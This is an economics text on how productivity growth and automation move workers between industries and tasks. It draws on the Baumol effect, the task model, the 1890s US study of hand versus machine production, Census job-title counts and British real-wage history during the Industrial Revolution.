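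Whether workers move into the stagnant part depends on how customers respond to its rising relative price. The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures this response: if the price of concerts rises by 1 per cent relative to radios, people buy ε per cent fewer concerts relative to radios. The two are complements if ε is below one, meaning that the mix people buy changes by a smaller percentage than the relative price, and substitutes if ε is above one.

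Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, derived the exact condition for a model in which industries differ only in the growth of their total factor productivity (TFP). For two industries, A and B, that make consumer goods:

growth of (workers in A ÷ workers in B) = (1 − ε) × (TFP growth in B − TFP growth in A)

Suppose TFP grows by 2 per cent a year in manufacturing (B) and by 0.5 per cent in services (A). Wages are the same in both, so the relative price of services rises by 1.5 per cent a year. Customers then reduce the relative quantity of services they buy by ε × 1.5 per cent a year, so relative spending on services grows by (1 − ε) × 1.5 per cent a year. In this model, relative employment in services grows at the same rate. The table starts with equal numbers of workers in each industry.

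| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in service workers relative to manufacturing workers | Service share of workers after 70 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.05% a year | 68% |
| 1 | none | 50% |
| 2 | −1.5% a year | 26% |

When the elasticity of substitution is below one, workers move to the industry where productivity grows more slowly. The hot-dog economy is the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero, because people don't substitute rolls for sausages. When the elasticity is exactly one, the price and quantity changes cancel out and workers stay where they are. When it is above one, customers buy less from the industry whose products are becoming relatively more expensive, and workers move to the industry where productivity grows faster. Factory cloth and handwoven cloth were close substitutes, so customers switched to factory cloth as it became cheaper, and employment shifted to the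 factories.

If the elasticity is below one, nearly all workers who make consumer goods eventually move to the industry that improves most slowly. The share of workers who make machines and other capital goods stays steady. The Baumol effect therefore creates jobs where technology has helped least. It needs at least one such industry to remain, and near-complete automation might not leave one.

Baumol also thought that growth in the whole economy would slow towards zero as workers moved into the stagnant industries. Ngai and Pissarides showed that adding capital to his model allows steady growth when growth is measured in units of manufactured goods. When it is measured by everything people consume, growth in their model slows as the stagnant industries' share of the economy rises, but it stays above zero because those industries can still buy better machines.

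### Telling the two effects apart

The Engel and Baumol effects can both move workers into services, but they differ in how they affect the quantity of services consumed. If people want more services because they are richer, services should become a larger share of the quantity consumed. If services are only getting more expensive, their share of spending should rise much faster than their share of the quantity consumed.

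Ngai and Pissarides cite 1983 international comparisons by Irving Kravis and colleagues, which fit the Baumol effect better because services' share of quantities varied far less across countries than their share of spending. A later study of many countries estimated an income elasticity of about one for services, which implies that the Engel effect would explain little of the movement between manufacturing and services. Quantities of services are hard to measure, though, so the comparison is not conclusive.

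The Engel effect is clearest in food, but the Baumol effect probably also moved workers out of farming. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) reports that American farm productivity grew by 1.9 per cent a year between 1948 and 1999, against 1.3 per cent in manufacturing. Food and manufactured goods are poor substitutes, so faster productivity growth in farming would have pushed workers off farms even if rising incomes had not shifted spending away from food.

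### The record in Britain and the United States

The table gives each sector's share of workers. Industry includes manufacturing, mining and construction. The British figures for 1381 and 1759 are from Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen's *When did Britain industrialise?* (2013), and those for 1851 to 1951 are from Deane and Cole. The American farm shares up to 2000 are from Weiss and from Dimitri and colleagues. The remaining figures are approximate.

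| Place and year | Farming | Industry | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1381 | 60% | 40% with services | |
| Britain, 1759 | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Britain, 1851 | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Britain, 1901 | 9% | 46% | 45% |
| Britain, 1951 | 5% | 49% | 46% |
| UK, mid-2020s | 1% | 15% | 84% |
| US, 1800 | 74% | 26% with services | |
| US, 1860 | 56% | 44% with services | |
| US, 1900 | 41% | 28% | 31% |
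| US, 1970 | 4% | 33% | 63% |
| US, 2000 | 2% | 22% | 76% |

Britain's shift out of farming began long before steam power. By 1759, before James Watt improved the steam engine, well over half of British workers were already outside farming. Broadberry and colleagues date much of the movement to between 1522 and 1700, and they argue that rising output per farm worker sustained it from the early seventeenth century. This agrees with the finding that English productivity growth began around 1600. Shaw-Taylor (2025), in *When did England and Wales industrialise?*, found that the share of men who made physical products was already high in 1701. Many were village carpenters, blacksmiths and weavers working at home.

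Nobody recorded the occupations of the whole population that early, so historians have to estimate them. Campop (2024), a Cambridge research group on population history, describes one method, which combines parish registers with wills and inventories of dead people's goods. Farmers were 20 times more likely than labourers to leave wills and inventories, so the researchers had to correct for this to avoid greatly overestimating the number of farmers. Their estimates cover only men, although a great many women spun yarn at home.

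During the Industrial Revolution, British workers moved in the opposite direction to the one Baumol described. According to a research summary quoted by the economics blog haskelecon (2020), labour productivity grew faster in industry than in farming, yet industry's share of workers rose. Export markets kept demand for British cloth and iron growing, and Britain could increasingly import food. Industry then employed between 43 and 49 per cent of workers for a century. Workers moved in the direction Baumol described after 1951, when industry lost roughly 6 million jobs and services gained about 18 million.

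In the United States, the number of farm workers grew from 1.3 million in 1800 to 6.3 million in 1860, even as farming's share of workers fell. How far the share fell depends on how historians classify the work of enslaved people. Lebergott put the farm share at 83 per cent in 1800, and Weiss put it nine points lower. Lebergott assumed that nearly all rural enslaved workers farmed, while Weiss estimated from census records that about a quarter of enslaved people aged ten and over did not. By Weiss's estimates, the shift out of farming before 1860 was smaller and steadier.

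Farming's share of American workers fell much faster in the twentieth century, to 21.5 per cent by 1930 and 16 per cent by 1945. Farms lost roughly 9 million workers over the century, while the country's labour force grew by about 113 million. According to Historical Statistics of the United States, a typical farm worker in 2000 produced more than fifteen times as much as one in 1900.

Even so, the shift took generations. In the fastest of these periods, from 1900 to 1930, farming's share fell by about 0.65 percentage points a year. Many families also left farming gradually, taking other jobs while they kept the farm. Dimitri and colleagues report that 54 per cent of farm households had income from off-farm work in 1970, and 93 per cent in 2002. The movement was not gentle for everyone, since more people left farms during the 1950s than lived on them in 2000.

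### Measuring the gains in other industries

These records show that workers moved, but not how many jobs productivity growth destroyed in one place and created in another. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, tried to estimate both, using data on 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. They left out farming, public administration and domestic service. The table shows average annual growth for some of their industries.

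| Industry | TFP | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical and optical equipment | 4.5% | −0.3% |
| Chemicals | 3.2% | −0.8% |
| Post and telecommunications | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| Textiles, clothing and leather | 2.1% | −4.0% |
| Retail | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Health and social work | −0.2% | 2.9% |
| Hotels and restaurants | −0.9% | 1.8% |
| Computer, research and other business services | −1.7% | 4.6% |

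Employment grew mostly in industries where measured productivity did not grow, as the Baumol effect predicts. But a table like this cannot show how productivity growth affected total employment, because gains in one industry also affect employment in others.

Economists calculate an industry's TFP from its own output, employment and wages, so a mistake in counting its workers would distort both productivity and employment and create a false link between them. Autor and Salomons avoided this by using productivity growth in the same industry abroad. For German car-making, they used the average for car-making in the other countries. This average predicts an industry's productivity at home fairly well because new techniques spread across borders. Errors or strikes in Germany cannot affect it. They then compared each industry's employment growth each year with productivity growth in the same year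 and the five years before, since the effects took about three years to build up.

Autor and Salomons found that an industry whose productivity grew faster by one standard deviation, or about 2.6 per cent, ended up with about 2 per cent fewer workers. The loss was about 1 per cent when they compared industries only with others in the same broad sector, such as manufacturing. Output rose and prices fell, but customers did not buy enough extra to keep all the workers employed. The fall in employment still appeared when Autor and Salomons weighted countries equally, dropped the self-employed or allowed for anything that affected a whole country in a given year. Estimates that used patents to measure innovation pointed in the same direction but were much less precise.

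Productivity growth in one industry can also raise employment in others by making their inputs cheaper. A shop that pays less for freight and telephone calls, for example, can cut its prices and sell more. Autor and Salomons estimated this effect using tables of what industries buy from one another. When an industry's suppliers became more productive by one standard deviation, employment in that industry rose by about 1 per cent. Telecommunications, wholesale trade, finance and transport contributed a lot, because they supply service industries that employ many people. Productivity growth among an industry's customers had little effect on its employment.

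Another source of jobs is total demand. Employment in a typical industry rose by about 0.6 per cent when real output in the rest of the economy rose by 1 per cent. Productivity growth raises total output, so Autor and Salomons attributed a share of these jobs to it. The table shows the resulting estimates in per cent a year, alongside the effects on the labour share.

| Source of the effect | Employment | Labour share |
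|---|---|---|
| An industry's own productivity | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Its suppliers' productivity | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| Its customers' productivity | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Growth in total demand | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| Changes in the relative size of industries | not applicable | −0.05 |
| Total | +0.48 | −0.27 |

Over 37 years, a gain of 0.48 per cent a year adds up to nearly a fifth more jobs than there would have been without the productivity growth. Those extra jobs account for a little over a third of the employment growth in these industries.

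### How far to trust the estimates

The job losses inside the industries that improved are the study's best-supported finding. The gains elsewhere depend on stronger assumptions, and the estimate for total demand is the weakest. Output rises when more people take jobs, even if productivity does not. High immigration, for example, would raise both total output and employment in nearly every industry. The estimate of 0.6 per cent therefore mixes the effect of demand on jobs with the effect of workers on output. Without the total-demand effect, the net gain in jobs falls from 0.48 to 0.18 per cent a year.

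The economist Richard Rogerson raised a related objection in a comment published with the study. Many things besides technology change an economy's total employment, and researchers usually control for them by comparing industries only within the same country and year. Autor and Salomons did this when estimating job losses within industries, but could not do it when estimating job gains from total demand, because the comparison would have removed those gains too. Rogerson also doubted that the study could separate an industry's own progress from its suppliers', because its productivity measure includes some of both. He thought the results were useful for showing which patterns any explanation must fit, but were not reliable estimates of cause and effect.

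Rogerson also pointed out that the study includes little analysis of how many people want to work. In a simple model where the income and substitution effects on working time cancel, productivity growth moves workers between industries but leaves total employment unchanged. If productivity growth added nearly a fifth to employment, it must have drawn in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the workforce or lived abroad. Autor and Salomons estimated effects on the number of jobs but did not test whether a larger share of the population had work.

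TFP is also a loose measure of automation, since it rises for many reasons. Martin Baily, one of two economists who commented on the study, said that much of the productivity growth in American retail came from large stores replacing small shops. Measured TFP also fell in 36 per cent of the study's observations. Industries seldom lose know-how, so some of these falls must reflect errors or causes other than technology. The other commenter, John Haltiwanger, said that new technology can lower an industry's productivity for several years while firms experiment with it, so five years of data may miss the later effects.

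Autor and Salomons's estimates imply that the labour share fell by about 10 per cent over the period, or roughly 6 percentage points from 67 per cent. Most of the fall happened within the industries whose productivity rose, where output grew faster than total pay. Cheaper inputs and higher demand created jobs in other industries but did not raise workers' share of income there, so they did not offset the fall.

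Technology explains the timing of changes in the labour share less well. The share rose in the 1970s, fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and fell fastest after 2000, when productivity growth was slowing. Autor and Salomons predicted a fall of 0.23 per cent a year for the 2000s, but the actual fall was 0.86 per cent. They found no clear link between productivity and the labour share in the 1970s and a negative one afterwards, so newer technology may have replaced workers more than older technology did. Rising property income explains part of the faster fall, and Robert Hall suggested in the discussion of their paper that firms' growing power over prices may also matter.

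Workers still gained from growth over these decades. Real hourly wages in the study's industries rose by 1.7 per cent a year on average, but the rate fell from 2.5 per cent in the 1970s to 1.1 per cent in the 2000s.

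## Automated tasks and new kinds of work

Autor and Salomons measured technology by productivity growth, which cannot distinguish a faster loom from one that runs without a weaver. Both raise output per hour, but only the self-running loom takes away the weaver's work. To separate such cases, economists divide production into tasks, steps that either a person or a machine can do, and treat a job as a bundle of tasks. This also lets them study work that did not exist before.

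### The task model

The most widely used model of automation and new tasks is in Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). Production can be pictured as a row of 100 tasks, ordered from those that suit machines best on the left to those that suit people best on the right. Machines do the tasks on the left, up to the point where people become cheaper, and better machines move that boundary to the right. New tasks appear at the right-hand end, where people have the greatest advantage, and the most outdated tasks on the left drop out of use, so the total stays at 100.

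In the simplest case, buyers spend a fixed 1 per cent of their money on each task, whatever it costs. The labour share then equals the share of tasks that people do, so

total pay = output × share of tasks done by people

If people do all 100 tasks and machines take over 20 of them, workers' share of output falls from 100 to 80 per cent. Output must then rise by 25 per cent (100/80 = 1.25) to keep total pay the same.

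| | Tasks done by people | Tasks done by machines | Output | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Machines take 20 tasks; output rises 10% | 80 | 20 | 110 | 88 |
| Machines take 20 tasks; output rises 25% | 80 | 20 | 125 | 100 |
| Output rises 10%, and 10 new tasks for people replace 10 that machines did | 90 | 10 | 110 | 99 |

The loss of 20 tasks is the displacement effect, and the rise in output is the productivity effect. The productivity effect helps workers because customers spend part of the gain on tasks that people still do. The 10 new tasks produce the reinstatement effect. Total pay is the wage multiplied by the number of workers, so a fall can mean lower wages, fewer jobs or both.

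The productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is. If the numbers of workers and machines stay the same, automating one more task raises output by roughly

task's share of spending × ln(cost with people / cost with machines)

A machine that does a task for 10 per cent less than a person therefore raises output by only about 0.1 per cent. If people did 60 of the 100 tasks before, losing one cuts the labour share from 60 to 59 per cent, a fall of 1.7 per cent, so total pay falls. Total pay holds up only if the machine costs less than a fifth as much as the person. In this model, workers do worse when the machine saves less. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" technologies for machines that replace people without raising productivity much, and give self-service checkout as an example.

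Firms adjust the number of machines they use, however. If they can get as many as they want at a steady price, any automation that cuts costs eventually raises the average real wage in this model, because each worker uses more equipment. The labour share still falls, and the people who used to do the automated tasks may earn less even as the average wage rises.

The effect of automation on the labour share also depends on whether spending on each task is fixed. If tasks are complements, the Baumol effect works within production as it does between industries, and spending shifts towards the tasks that people still do. The labour share then falls by less than it would with fixed spending, and may not fall at all.

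Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that, without new tasks, the model's predictions do not fit the record. Because automation rarely reverses, the model predicts that the labour share will mostly fall and that people will crowd into fewer kinds of work. The labour share has instead risen in some decades and fallen in others, and the variety of work has grown. The growth in variety is better evidence for new tasks than the labour share is, because complementary tasks could also have held the labour share up.

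### Why the remaining tasks can gain value

In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed on the space shuttle Challenger, and the shuttle broke apart. The economist Michael Kremer named a 1993 model after it, in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. If q is the chance that a step goes right, the share of products that work is

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Suppose a product works only if all ten steps in making it go right. If each step goes right 90 per cent of the time, 35 per cent of products work. If machines take over five of the steps and never fail, 59 per cent work. If one of the remaining workers then becomes more careful and gets their step right 95 per cent of the time, the share of working products rises by 3.3 percentage points. Without the machines, the same improvement would have raised it by 1.9 points, so automation makes the worker's extra care worth 1.7 times as much to the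 employer.

Autor used this model in his 2015 essay to explain why automating part of a job often makes the rest more valuable. Workers can also spend the time they save on the remaining tasks, as bank tellers did. But only people who can do those tasks gain. A builder who can use a shovel but not an excavator gains nothing from the excavator. If many people can do the remaining work, competition keeps its pay down.

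The same multiplication also raises the reward for replacing the last worker. If ten workers each do one step and succeed 90 per cent of the time, replacing one of them with a perfect machine adds 3.9 percentage points to the share of working products. If the other nine steps are already perfect, replacing the tenth worker adds 10 points. The O-ring argument therefore explains why pay for the remaining tasks can rise while machines cannot do them, but it is no reason to expect that machines will never learn to do them.

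### Steam power, task by task

Economists seldom have data on individual tasks, but one old government study recorded them. In 1894 Congress asked the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery affected workers and costs. His staff spent five years comparing hand and machine production of 672 products, recording the workers, tools, power source and time for every step. Wright thought the results could not be added up, and almost nobody used them for about a century. Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) digitised the study for *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* and analysed 610 of the manufactured products.

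One of the products was 100 pairs of men's laced shoes. A shoemaker working by hand did 72 tasks to make them, including tracing the customer's feet and carving a wooden form to shape each pair. The factory had 173 tasks, 80 of them powered by steam, and bought its wooden forms in standard sizes from another firm. The shoemaker chose leather for the whole shoe in one step, while the factory had separate steps for sorting the uppers, soles, insoles and heels.

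Across all the products, machine methods took about a seventh as long as hand methods. The table shows what happened to the tasks.

| | Share of tasks | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand tasks that disappeared | 4% | 3% |
| Hand tasks with a single machine counterpart | 67% | 60% |
| Hand tasks that factories split, merged or rearranged | 28% | 37% |
| Machine tasks with no hand equivalent | 33% | 16% |

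A third of the factory's tasks were new. Some, such as stoking and maintaining the steam engine, came directly from the machinery. More were supervising, inspecting and packing, which the factory needed because no single worker was responsible for the finished product.

Atack and colleagues conclude that the new tasks raised demand for labour on balance, because their share of factory time was five times the share of hand time that had gone to the abandoned tasks. But the new tasks took fewer hours per product than the abandoned ones. A product that took 100 hours by hand took about 14 by machine. New tasks took about 2 of those 14 hours, while the abandoned tasks had taken about 3 of the 100. New tasks therefore replaced only a small part of the labour saved on each product. Total hours could grow only if sales rose more than sevenfold, as they did in many industries, including cotton cloth.

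The count of new work is too low because it leaves out the people who built the machines, mined the coal or made the wooden forms. The products were also not a random sample, and the investigators scaled up the hand shoemaker's time as if he had made 100 pairs. These problems affect the exact size of the time saving, but they are unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference.

Steam was an important source of the productivity gain, but not the only one. Relative to the time they had taken by hand, tasks that gained steam power took about a third as long as tasks that did not. The gap is smaller after allowing for how slow each task had been by hand, and Atack and colleagues do not claim that steam caused all of it. More than half of factory tasks used neither steam nor water power. Much of the rest of the gain came from dividing the work more finely. The typical hand worker did two of the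 recorded tasks, and the typical factory worker did one.

This division of labour also changed what workers had to learn. An artisan had to master the whole product and run a small business, while a factory hand could learn one or two operations quickly on the job. Atack, Margo and Rhode found in *Deskilling*, a later analysis of the same data, that powered machinery explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the loss of skill. The standard task model omits the division of labour and allows the same people to do the work before and after mechanisation. In practice, factories hired different people from those who had run the workshops. Village blacksmiths, for example, turned from making tools to repairing them or went out of business, and by the end of the century the manufacturing census no longer listed blacksmithing as an industry.

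### Displacement and reinstatement since 1947

Nobody has repeated the 1890s study for the whole economy, so Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred changes in tasks from the labour share. They used official figures on output, pay and capital for about 60 American industries between 1947 and 2017. For each industry, they calculated how much the labour share should have changed because wages rose relative to the cost of machines. They attributed the rest to changes in the tasks people did. They counted a negative remainder over five years as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement.

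| Effect on total pay per head of population, % a year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Actual growth, including smaller effects | +2.5 | +1.3 |

Before 1987, new tasks made up almost exactly for those lost to automation. Over the next 30 years, automation displaced workers faster and new tasks created work more slowly, which together left total pay about 10 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. But most of the slowdown in pay growth came from slower productivity growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo suspect that the shift in tasks and the productivity slowdown are connected, and that firms have recently adopted too many "so-so technologies", which replace workers but raise productivity only slightly.

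These estimates are reliable only if changes in tasks moved the labour share, because they are not based on direct data about tasks. The labour share also falls when firms gain more power to raise prices or move their most labour-intensive steps abroad, and the method counts both as displacement. It may also count a rise in the labour share as reinstatement when the share rose only because machines became cheaper at tasks they already did.

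The near-perfect balance before 1987 is also less striking than it looks, because the labour share was fairly stable in those decades and the two estimates therefore had to roughly cancel out. An industry that automated ten tasks and created ten similar ones within five years would show neither displacement nor reinstatement, so both were probably larger than estimated. The estimates are better evidence that the balance shifted towards displacement after 1987 than of how many tasks were automated or created.

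### Counting new job titles

The names people give their jobs are more direct evidence of new work. American census respondents describe their occupation in their own words, and clerks code the answers using an index of about 35,000 titles. When several answers fit no existing title, managers decide whether the job is distinct and common enough to add. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared editions of this index from 1930 to 2018 to find the titles added in each decade. They tried to exclude titles that only reworded existing ones, such as "software applications developer", because "software developer" was already in the index.

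| Edition | New title linked to technology | New title linked to tastes, incomes or needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Airplane designer | Tattooer |
| 1970 | Engineer, computer application | Mental-health counselor |
| 2000 | Artificial intelligence specialist | Amusement park worker |
| 2010 | Wind turbine technician | Sommelier |
| 2018 | Cybersecurity analyst | Drama therapist |

David Autor and his colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added to the Census Bureau's index of occupations since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers. The index does not record how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if a fifth of the titles in an occupation were new, a fifth of its workers held them.

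That assumption now looks too generous. For their 2026 paper, Autor and colleagues used confidential answers that workers gave between 2011 and 2023, and matched each answer to the closest job title. They found 18.3 per cent of workers in titles added since 1970, whereas the older method implies about a third. The older method assumes that a new job has its full number of workers from the start, but few people hold it at first. If the method exaggerates just as much over the longer period, the share of workers in titles added since 1940 would be nearer a third than 60 per cent. The error may be smaller for older titles, which have had more time to gain workers. The direct count may also be a little low, because it counts doubtful matches as old work.

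### When new work is old work renamed

A new job title does not always mean a new activity. Waiters poured and recommended wine long before the index included "sommelier" in 2010, and people painted nails long before it included "technician, fingernail" in 2000. New titles appear when enough people specialise in something. If one general clerk's work is divided among three specialists, the index grows by three titles even though the office does the same work as before. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that many new titles reflect a new skill within an existing activity, or a niche that has grown.

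New titles can also enter the index late. The Wright brothers gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventor in 1910, but "Airplane designer" entered the index only in 1950. Because the Census Bureau seldom deletes old titles, the index cannot show how much work has disappeared.

Pay provides a rough test of whether new job titles involve new work. If a title is just a new name, its holders should earn the same as similar people in the same occupation. Autor and colleagues found that workers with new titles earned 1.8 per cent more than others of similar age and education in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was 3.8 per cent for titles linked to technology and 1.0 per cent for the rest. Employers may choose abler people for new jobs, which would also produce a premium. Even so, the results suggest that many of the technology-linked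 titles required scarce skills, while many of the others were little more than new names for existing work.

The premium is also smaller for older titles. It was nearly 5 per cent for titles that entered the index after 2000, 1.6 per cent for those from the 1980s and 1990s, and slightly below zero for those from the 1970s. The most likely explanation is that the skill stops being scarce as more people learn it. If so, workers need a steady supply of new work to keep the premium, since each batch of titles loses it within a few decades.

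### Inventions that create work and inventions that replace it

In *New Frontiers*, Autor and colleagues also tested which inventions lead to new work. They compared the text of every US patent issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. The government's Dictionary of Occupational Titles lists the tasks that workers do, so a patent that resembles it may automate those tasks. The census titles describe what an occupation provides, so a patent that resembles them may improve or extend the service. The paper calls this second kind of invention augmenting.

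For example, a 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine counts as automating the work of mail handlers, while a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmenting the work of beauticians. Many patents are harder to classify. One for a wash-and-wear coat counts as automating laundry work, although the coat only reduces the need for laundry. Both kinds of patent also tend to apply to the same occupations, which makes their effects harder to separate.

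An occupation with 10 per cent more exposure to augmenting patents gained new titles about 2 per cent faster over a decade, while automating patents had no clear effect on new titles. Employment and total pay grew in occupations exposed to augmenting patents and shrank in those exposed to automating ones. To check that growing occupations were not simply attracting inventors, Autor and colleagues repeated the analysis using only patents that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, and the results held.

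They also found that automating inventions have reduced demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than before, while the positive effect of augmenting inventions has not grown. They warn that their measures of exposure are too crude for a definite conclusion. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, which use industry accounts instead of patents, show a similar pattern.

### Where new tasks come from

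New tasks come from growing demand as well as from inventions. When customers want more of what an occupation provides, it becomes worthwhile for workers to specialise within that occupation. Autor and colleagues tested this using changes in demand that had little to do with technology in the occupation itself. Occupations that lost business to Chinese imports after 1990 gained fewer new job titles than similar occupations, although they had not lagged behind in the previous two decades. Occupations whose customers became more numerous as the population aged gained more. Growing demand therefore helps to explain the new jobs in personal services, where few inventions extend what workers do.

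Governments can also create new kinds of work, at least on a wartime scale. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in many places that were not industrial centres. Autor and colleagues compared counties that received a plant worth at least $10 million with similar counties that did not. In 1940, before the plants were built, the share of workers in new job titles was the same in both groups. By 1950, when the average share was about 7 per cent, it was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants. The gap was roughly twice as large within manufacturing. Nearly all of the extra new work was linked to technology.

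Much of the new work went to local people. Workers who had lived in these counties in 1940 were 0.4 percentage points more likely than others to be in new work in 1950, whether or not they had moved. The effect is small and comes from a period of very high demand for labour, so it is weak evidence of what an ordinary subsidy would do.

In both 1950 and the 2010s, young, educated and urban people were the most likely to have new work, even within the same occupation. Of the people who had new work in 1940, 19 per cent had it again in 1950, many of them in titles that were newer still, compared with 7 per cent of those who had been in older jobs. The people who lose old tasks are therefore often not the ones who get new ones.

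### The pace of occupational change

If machines were taking over tasks faster than ever, workers should be moving between occupations faster than ever. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) tested this in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, using census data going back to 1880. They sorted jobs into 20 groups and added up how much each group's share of employment changed over a decade, counting rises and falls alike, to get a total they call "churn". Between 2012 and 2022, for example, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 per cent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 per cent, which together add 3.1 points to churn.

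Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970. Farm work was still disappearing, clerical and professional work was growing fast, and transport's share of jobs fell from 15 to 8 per cent as cars and lorries replaced railways. Churn from 1990 to 2017 was the lowest since 1880, although public worry about automation was intense for much of that period.

This can be consistent with the estimates that displacement sped up after 1987, because churn between 20 broad groups misses changes of tasks within a group, such as when a machinist starts writing programs for a cutting machine. It also misses falls in pay that leave the number of jobs unchanged. On the other hand, churn includes movements that technology did not cause, such as those that followed women's entry into paid work and rising education. It is therefore good evidence that fewer people have had to change their broad line of work in recent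 decades, but weaker evidence that machines have been taking over fewer tasks.

The period of low job churn may be over. Deming and colleagues found that churn rose sharply after the pandemic. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, while the economy overall added 19 million jobs. Science, engineering and computing jobs grew from 6.5 per cent of employment in 2010 to nearly 10 per cent in 2024. Some of these changes may be lasting effects of the pandemic, and online shopping explains much of the decline in retail.

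### From muscle to routine to judgement and care

Machines have taken over different human abilities at different times. In 1880 more than 40 per cent of American workers farmed and about 40 per cent had blue-collar jobs, so most people earned their living largely with their muscles. Steam-powered threshing raised a farm worker's output of threshed grain more than a hundredfold, but farms took about half a century to adopt it and did not finish mechanising until the tractor arrived.

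Factories and offices still needed people for steps that took little strength but constant attention, such as feeding machines, sorting parts, typing letters and keeping accounts. Much of this work was routine, meaning a person could do it by following fixed rules. From the 1970s, computers took over many such steps, because programmers could write the rules down. Since 1990, the share of American workers in secretarial jobs and in back-office jobs such as billing has fallen by more than half.

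The jobs that grew relied on abilities that are hard to reduce to rules. Managers, engineers, teachers, doctors and other professionals made up less than 10 per cent of workers in 1880 and about 45 per cent in 2024. Work that requires a person to be physically present, such as nursing, cleaning and serving food, also grew as a share of employment, though most of these low-paid services have stopped increasing their share since about 2010.

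Between 1940 and 1980, many new job titles were in production and clerical work, which paid middling wages. Since then, most have been in the professions or in low-paid services. Autor and colleagues found that college-educated workers moved from middle-paid work into new professional jobs, while new work for people without a degree shifted mostly into low-paid personal and health services. For many of them, the new work paid less than the work it replaced.

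For much of the computer age, jobs that depended on judgement were hard to automate because judgement is difficult to write down as rules. Machine-learning programs, including today's AI systems, infer patterns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. They can therefore learn tasks that nobody knows how to describe, including much of the professional work that people moved into as computers took over routine tasks.

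## What happened to the workers who were displaced

Employment can grow in an industry while its workers get poorer. Between 1806 and 1820, employment in the British cotton industry rose by about a third, from 274,000 to 366,000. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, calculate that the workers' average weekly pay fell over the same period from 200 old pence to 108, a drop of about half after adjusting for prices. Losses like these do not show up in figures for the whole economy, and historians disagree about how well even the average worker did.

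### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels accused English industrialists of growing rich on the misery of wage earners. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) found that British real wages did lag far behind output per worker for about 60 years before catching up.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

Allen explains both halves with a growth model in which only property owners save. New machines made capital more valuable, and the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 per cent in the mid-nineteenth. Owners reinvested much of the profit in mills and machines. While equipment was scarce, its owners took most of the gains. Once enough had accumulated, wages rose in line with output.

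Bouscasse and colleagues blame population growth for the pause. Historians also point to bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain and kept food expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the pause without harvests or tariffs, but this does not show that they were unimportant, since different causes could produce the same curve.

The size of the pause depends on whose wage figures one uses. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compared four wage estimates and recalculated the growth of output per worker from 1780 to 1840 as 38 or 39 per cent instead of 46.

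| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 | Compared with output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% | far behind |
| Allen | 18% | far behind |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% | slightly behind |
| Clark | 46.5% | ahead |

By Feinstein's figures, most of the gains went to people other than wage earners, while by Clark's, workers did better than the economy as a whole. The series differ in the pay they record and in the prices they use to adjust it. Allen and Crafts both reject Clark's wage data, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's either, so the lower figures have more support. None of the four series shows whether hourly pay rose. If the working year lengthened by about a fifth, as Voth's court records suggest, part of any rise in earnings was pay for extra work.

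Crafts's main objection to Allen is about which prices to use when measuring wages. Suppose a mill worker's pay stays the same while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread does not change. The wage still buys the worker the same amount of bread, but it is now worth twice as much of the cloth the employer sells. Bread is the right measure for living standards, but the labour share depends on the wage measured in cloth, because that determines how much of the firm's revenue goes on wages.

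Something similar happened in Britain, where factory goods became much cheaper and food did not. In Crafts's figures, pay rose 21 per cent between 1780 and 1840 when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but 44 per cent when adjusted for the prices of what the country produced. The resulting estimates of the labour share differ greatly from Allen's.

| Year | Labour share, Allen | Labour share, Crafts |
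|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 56.5% | 61.0% |
| 1800 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1830 | 49.9% | 60.7% |
| 1860 | 44.4% | 60.2% |

Crafts agrees that the owners of capital gained, since their share of income rose from 17 to 31 per cent between 1770 and 1860. But they gained mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22 to 8.5 per cent. Foreign customers probably gained too, because the price of British exports fell by almost half relative to imports between 1801 and 1840.

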